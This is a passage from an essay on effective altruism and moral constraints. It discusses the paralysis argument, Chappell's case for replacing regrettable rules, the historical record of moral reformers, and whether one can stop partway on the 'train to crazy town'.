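Staying at home would not be the better choice if saving people yourself also counted double. MacAskill and Mogensen rule out this extra weight with another example. You have one dose of a drug, which you can use to save one person or leave for somebody else to save five. It would be absurd to use the dose yourself just so that you did the saving.

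They do not want anyone to sit at home. They think the most promising escape, shown in the last row, is to devote oneself to improving the distant future, so that the expected benefits exceed even the double-weighted harms. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* says that people who reject consequentialism must do this, stay paralysed or change some of their core moral beliefs. Many had assumed that constraints left them free to decide how much to care about the distant future.

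MacAskill and Mogensen consider six objections and find none convincing. One is that a person does not do harm if the harm comes about through other people's voluntary choices. Common sense partly supports this objection, since nobody blames a shopper for a crash that a stranger has fifty years later. But it can't be right in every case, because a person who sells a gun to a customer bent on murder has surely done something wrong. A better version would concern what people can foresee about their own acts, but its defenders would have to explain why knowing that some deaths will follow is not enough to count as doing harm.

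The argument is weaker against narrower constraints. People can buy milk without lying or intending anyone's death, so constraints on lying and intentional killing do not lead to paralysis. A fundraiser could accept the whole argument and still believe that misleading donors is wrong in itself.

### Chappell's case for replacing regrettable rules

In February 2026 Chappell argued that either consequentialism is correct or morality is regrettable and well-meaning people should work together to avoid following it. He asks readers to imagine a headline announcing that somebody has faced the footbridge dilemma in real life, before they learn whether the person pushed one man to his death or let five die. Chappell thinks any decent person would hope that only one had died, provided that nothing worse followed. If pushing is wrong, that person is hoping that a stranger acted wrongly. And if people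 generally have reason to hope that others will break a rule, he argues, they have reason to stop teaching it.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog objected to an earlier version that nobody can change the moral law. Chappell has three answers, each a fallback in case the previous one fails:

1. Following a correct morality should not predictably lead to regrettable results. Deontology does, so it is probably false.
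2. People can have good reason to rid themselves even of a correct standard. If a demon were going to torture everyone unless Chappell came to believe that grass is purple, he would take a pill that made him believe it, although the belief would be irrational.
3. Even if it would be wrong to change people's moral dispositions in this way, it would do so much good that it could hardly be a serious wrong.

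A defender of constraints can reject the link between what we hope for and what we may do. If a thief robbed a billionaire and built a hospital, you might be glad that the hospital existed and still think the theft was wrong. Chappell accepts that deontologists can separate the two, but argues that a rule loses much of its authority if only the person obeying it has a reason to want it obeyed. Other people may have such a reason, though, because anyone who could one day be the man on the footbridge has an interest in living among people who would not push him. Chappell would reply that the same person is five times as likely to be one of the five people on the track as to be the man on the footbridge.

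The argument also concerns rules that people follow successfully. Chappell would teach consequentialism to children who could apply it competently, such as young angels. Human children would make errors in applying it, and he recommends firm rules in practice because of such errors. His argument therefore challenges the claim that constraints matter in themselves, but it gives nobody a reason to relax the rule against misleading donors.

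### The record of moral reform

Ord told 80,000 Hours that the theories furthest from our current beliefs are also less likely to contain the prejudices of our time. He calls this "reformative power" and gives the early utilitarians as examples. Bentham wanted to decriminalise homosexuality because he saw it as a crime without a victim. He did not dare to publish his main essay on it, written in about 1785, and England went on hanging men for sodomy until 1835. Bentham also argued for legal protection for animals and better treatment of prisoners. In 1867, Mill asked Parliament to give women the vote on the same terms as men, and lost by 196 votes to 73.

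But Ord also saw a danger in reformative power, since a theory that often contradicts our intuitions may recommend things that really are wrong. He thinks most new moral ideas are mistaken, and advises people who have one to discuss it with others and listen to its critics. Eugenics was a new moral idea in the early twentieth century. Its supporters argued that compulsory sterilisation would benefit future generations, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people.

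Utilitarians were not free of prejudice either. Mill worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and wrote in *On Liberty* that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if the aim was to improve them. Reform also did not depend on utilitarians. Many leading campaigners against slavery were Quakers or evangelical Christians, who appealed to God's law and the rights of the enslaved.

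It is hard to say whether common sense or its reformers have the better record, because nobody has a complete list of forgotten moral proposals. History books favour reformers whose ideas won. A person who reads about Bentham and Mill may conclude that ignoring common sense usually leads to progress, without ever hearing of the reformers whom people rightly ignored.

The examples all concern what people may do to others. Bentham and Mill wanted to stop people from punishing or excluding others, while the eugenicists wanted permission to operate on people without their consent.

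### A rule that adds duties but keeps prohibitions

This suggests a rule that new moral arguments may add duties to help but may not remove prohibitions on harm. The rule would have allowed Bentham's reform, because he opposed a prohibition on something harmless, and would have blocked compulsory sterilisation. Chappell (2026) recommends a similar asymmetry in *The train to crazy town*. He would divide resources among several credible moral outlooks, so that unusual arguments get some support, but he treats any argument for harming people or breaking important norms as probably mistaken.

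The case for the asymmetry is that errors in one direction usually do more harm. Someone who wrongly accepts a duty to protect shrimps wastes some of their own money and can stop when they change their mind, whereas someone who wrongly decides that fraud is permissible loses other people's money. The prohibition on fraud also has a long history, while a clever argument for an exception may be new.

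Four cases show how the rule works and where it has trouble:

| Case | What the new argument does | Result under the rule | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading appeal to donors | Removes a prohibition | Forbidden | An undiscovered lie may not count as harm |
| Giving away most of one's income | Adds a duty | Required | Nothing limits the sacrifice |
| Sabotaging a rival group | Removes a prohibition | Forbidden | Each group may claim to be defending others |
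| Lying and breaking the law to help slaves escape | Removes a prohibition | Forbidden | These people acted rightly |

The rule forbids the misleading leaflet only if an undiscovered lie counts as harm, and people who value only happiness would deny that it does. To close this gap, the rule has to explicitly forbid lying, stealing and breaking promises.

The rule offers no protection against extreme giving. Ord told 80,000 Hours that common sense also gives people prerogatives, such as the freedom to decide how many children to have. The rule lets new duties override all of these prerogatives. If Singer's argument is sound, a fundraiser who follows the rule must give away most of their salary, and has to stop only when giving more would mean neglecting their children or breaking another existing obligation.

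The rule could instead let new arguments add reasons to help without turning them into duties. Ord similarly came to see saving lives less as an obligation, as Singer had presented it, and more as something he strongly wanted to do. This version of the rule leaves the fundraiser free to keep some of their salary, but it also has less power to reform. For example, a slaveholder who heard a new argument for freeing his slaves could have treated it as a reason to be generous rather than a duty.

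Suppose a group that wants a larger future population considers sabotaging a group that wants a smaller one by deleting its mailing list. The rule forbids this, however much is at stake. But common sense already allows people to use some force against someone who is about to hurt others, so if the first group persuades itself that its rivals are dangerous, it can present the sabotage as defence without needing a new moral argument. The second group can do the same. To prevent this, the rule would have to limit defence to threats that people outside the dispute can recognise. That would sometimes stop a group from defending itself or others when it had correctly seen a danger before everyone else.

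The case of fugitive slaves is the most serious problem for the rule. In 1848, juries in Delaware ordered the Quaker Thomas Garrett to pay slaveholders thousands of dollars for helping a family escape. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, anyone who helped a slave escape could be fined $1,000 and jailed for six months. People who hid fugitives lied to slave catchers, and many of their neighbours thought they were stealing. Someone who applied the rule using the common sense of a slaveholding town would have told them to campaign for abolition and let the fugitives be caught.

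One way to repair the rule is to let new arguments extend existing protections to more people. Most people already think you may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Once someone accepts that a slave has the same rights as anyone else, lying to a slave catcher falls under the same exception. Garrett therefore did not need to believe that the greater good can justify harming innocent people.

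However, an activist who believes that a mink has a right to life could also use the repaired rule to justify breaking into a fur farm. Someone who believes that abortion is murder could reason the same way about attacking a doctor, and a few have done so. Allowing concealment but forbidding violence would separate Garrett from John Brown, whose men killed five pro-slavery settlers in Kansas in 1856. But common sense permits violence to stop a murder, so the ban on violence would be an added restriction that doesn't follow from the exception. People who apply the rule therefore have to judge which new claims about victims are correct, the kind of question the rule was meant to help them avoid.

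### Whether stopping partway can be principled

Someone who follows this rule accepts impartial concern for strangers when it requires giving and ignores it when it requires stealing. Effective altruists call the worry that this is inconsistent the "train to crazy town". Each stop is a stranger conclusion than the last, and nobody can explain why they got off where they did. McLaughlin (2022), in *Getting on a different train*, asks whether passengers can get off at all. Each conclusion seems to follow from the same premise, that everyone's interests should be weighed impartially, so a person who rejects a later conclusion may already have accepted everything needed to prove it.

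McLaughlin builds on a 1996 argument by Tyler Cowen. Suppose one option is better than another in every respect except the amount of wellbeing it produces, and we keep adding wellbeing to the other. Cowen showed that if a theory can rank any two options, either wellbeing eventually outweighs everything else or each extra unit comes to count for almost nothing.

For example, suppose the fundraiser thinks that a lie is as bad as losing 50 lives. If every life counts equally, any lie that saves more than 50 will be right. To prevent this, they could cap the value of saving lives at 40 units, below the lie's 50, by making L lives worth 40 × L/(L + 100). But then saving ten lives is worth 3.6 units, more than the 3.2 gained by saving 10,000 lives instead of 1,000. Effective altruists joined the movement because they thought numbers mattered, so few could accept that.

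McLaughlin avoids the problem by denying that every pair of options can be ranked. Some values may be too different to measure on one scale, and people then have to use judgement that depends on the situation. He was more than 60 per cent confident in a view of this kind. He thinks comparing totals works well for choosing between charities, where researchers have found large differences in cost-effectiveness. In his view, Karnofsky's moderate effective altruists show that people can use such comparisons without letting them decide everything. MacAskill had told Cowen that moral reasoning should be more ambitious, but McLaughlin replied that ambition cannot remove a contradiction.

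He concedes that no principle determines where to stop, but he borrows Bernard Williams's point that it can be entirely principled to insist on a line somewhere even if there is no particular place it has to go. For example, a country has good reason to set a voting age, even though nothing happens on a person's eighteenth birthday that makes them fit to vote. A moderate deontologist who cannot say exactly how many lives would justify killing Chuck can give the same reply.

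One commenter thought people could do without principles, follow them to absurd conclusions, or use them until the implications became too absurd. McLaughlin answered that there were other possibilities, such as using several principles until they conflict, but that any higher principle for choosing between these approaches would face the same problem. A reader hoped that weighing rival theories would help. McLaughlin replied that anyone who avoids extreme results by leaving some theories incomparable has already accepted what he was proposing. He called this position an "unstable halfway house" because it allows incomparable values when people choose between theories but not within each theory.

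*Why EA needs to be more conservative*, a 2023 response to the essay, proposes that where the line falls depends on what a person is responsible for. A parent who buys an ice cream can give it to their own child without checking whether another child would enjoy it more, and a doctor should think only about making patients better. A ruler deciding where to build a hospital has to consider everyone in the country. This fits many ordinary judgements, but a foundation that spends billions looks more like a ruler than a parent, so it would have the most freedom to maximise where its mistakes would do the most damage. The essay's answer is that people working on that scale should put avoiding disasters ahead of achieving gains. That is sensible advice for most governments, but it would not restrain someone who wanted to break the rules to prevent human extinction.

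Legislators set a voting age before they know how any particular person will vote, and they apply it to everyone. A private stopping point often lacks both features. If the fundraiser decides how many lives would justify a lie only when tempted to tell it, they can choose a number that permits it. If they tell their colleagues in advance that they will never mislead donors, they cannot quietly change that limit later. They might still have set it in the wrong place, as Garrett's neighbours did.
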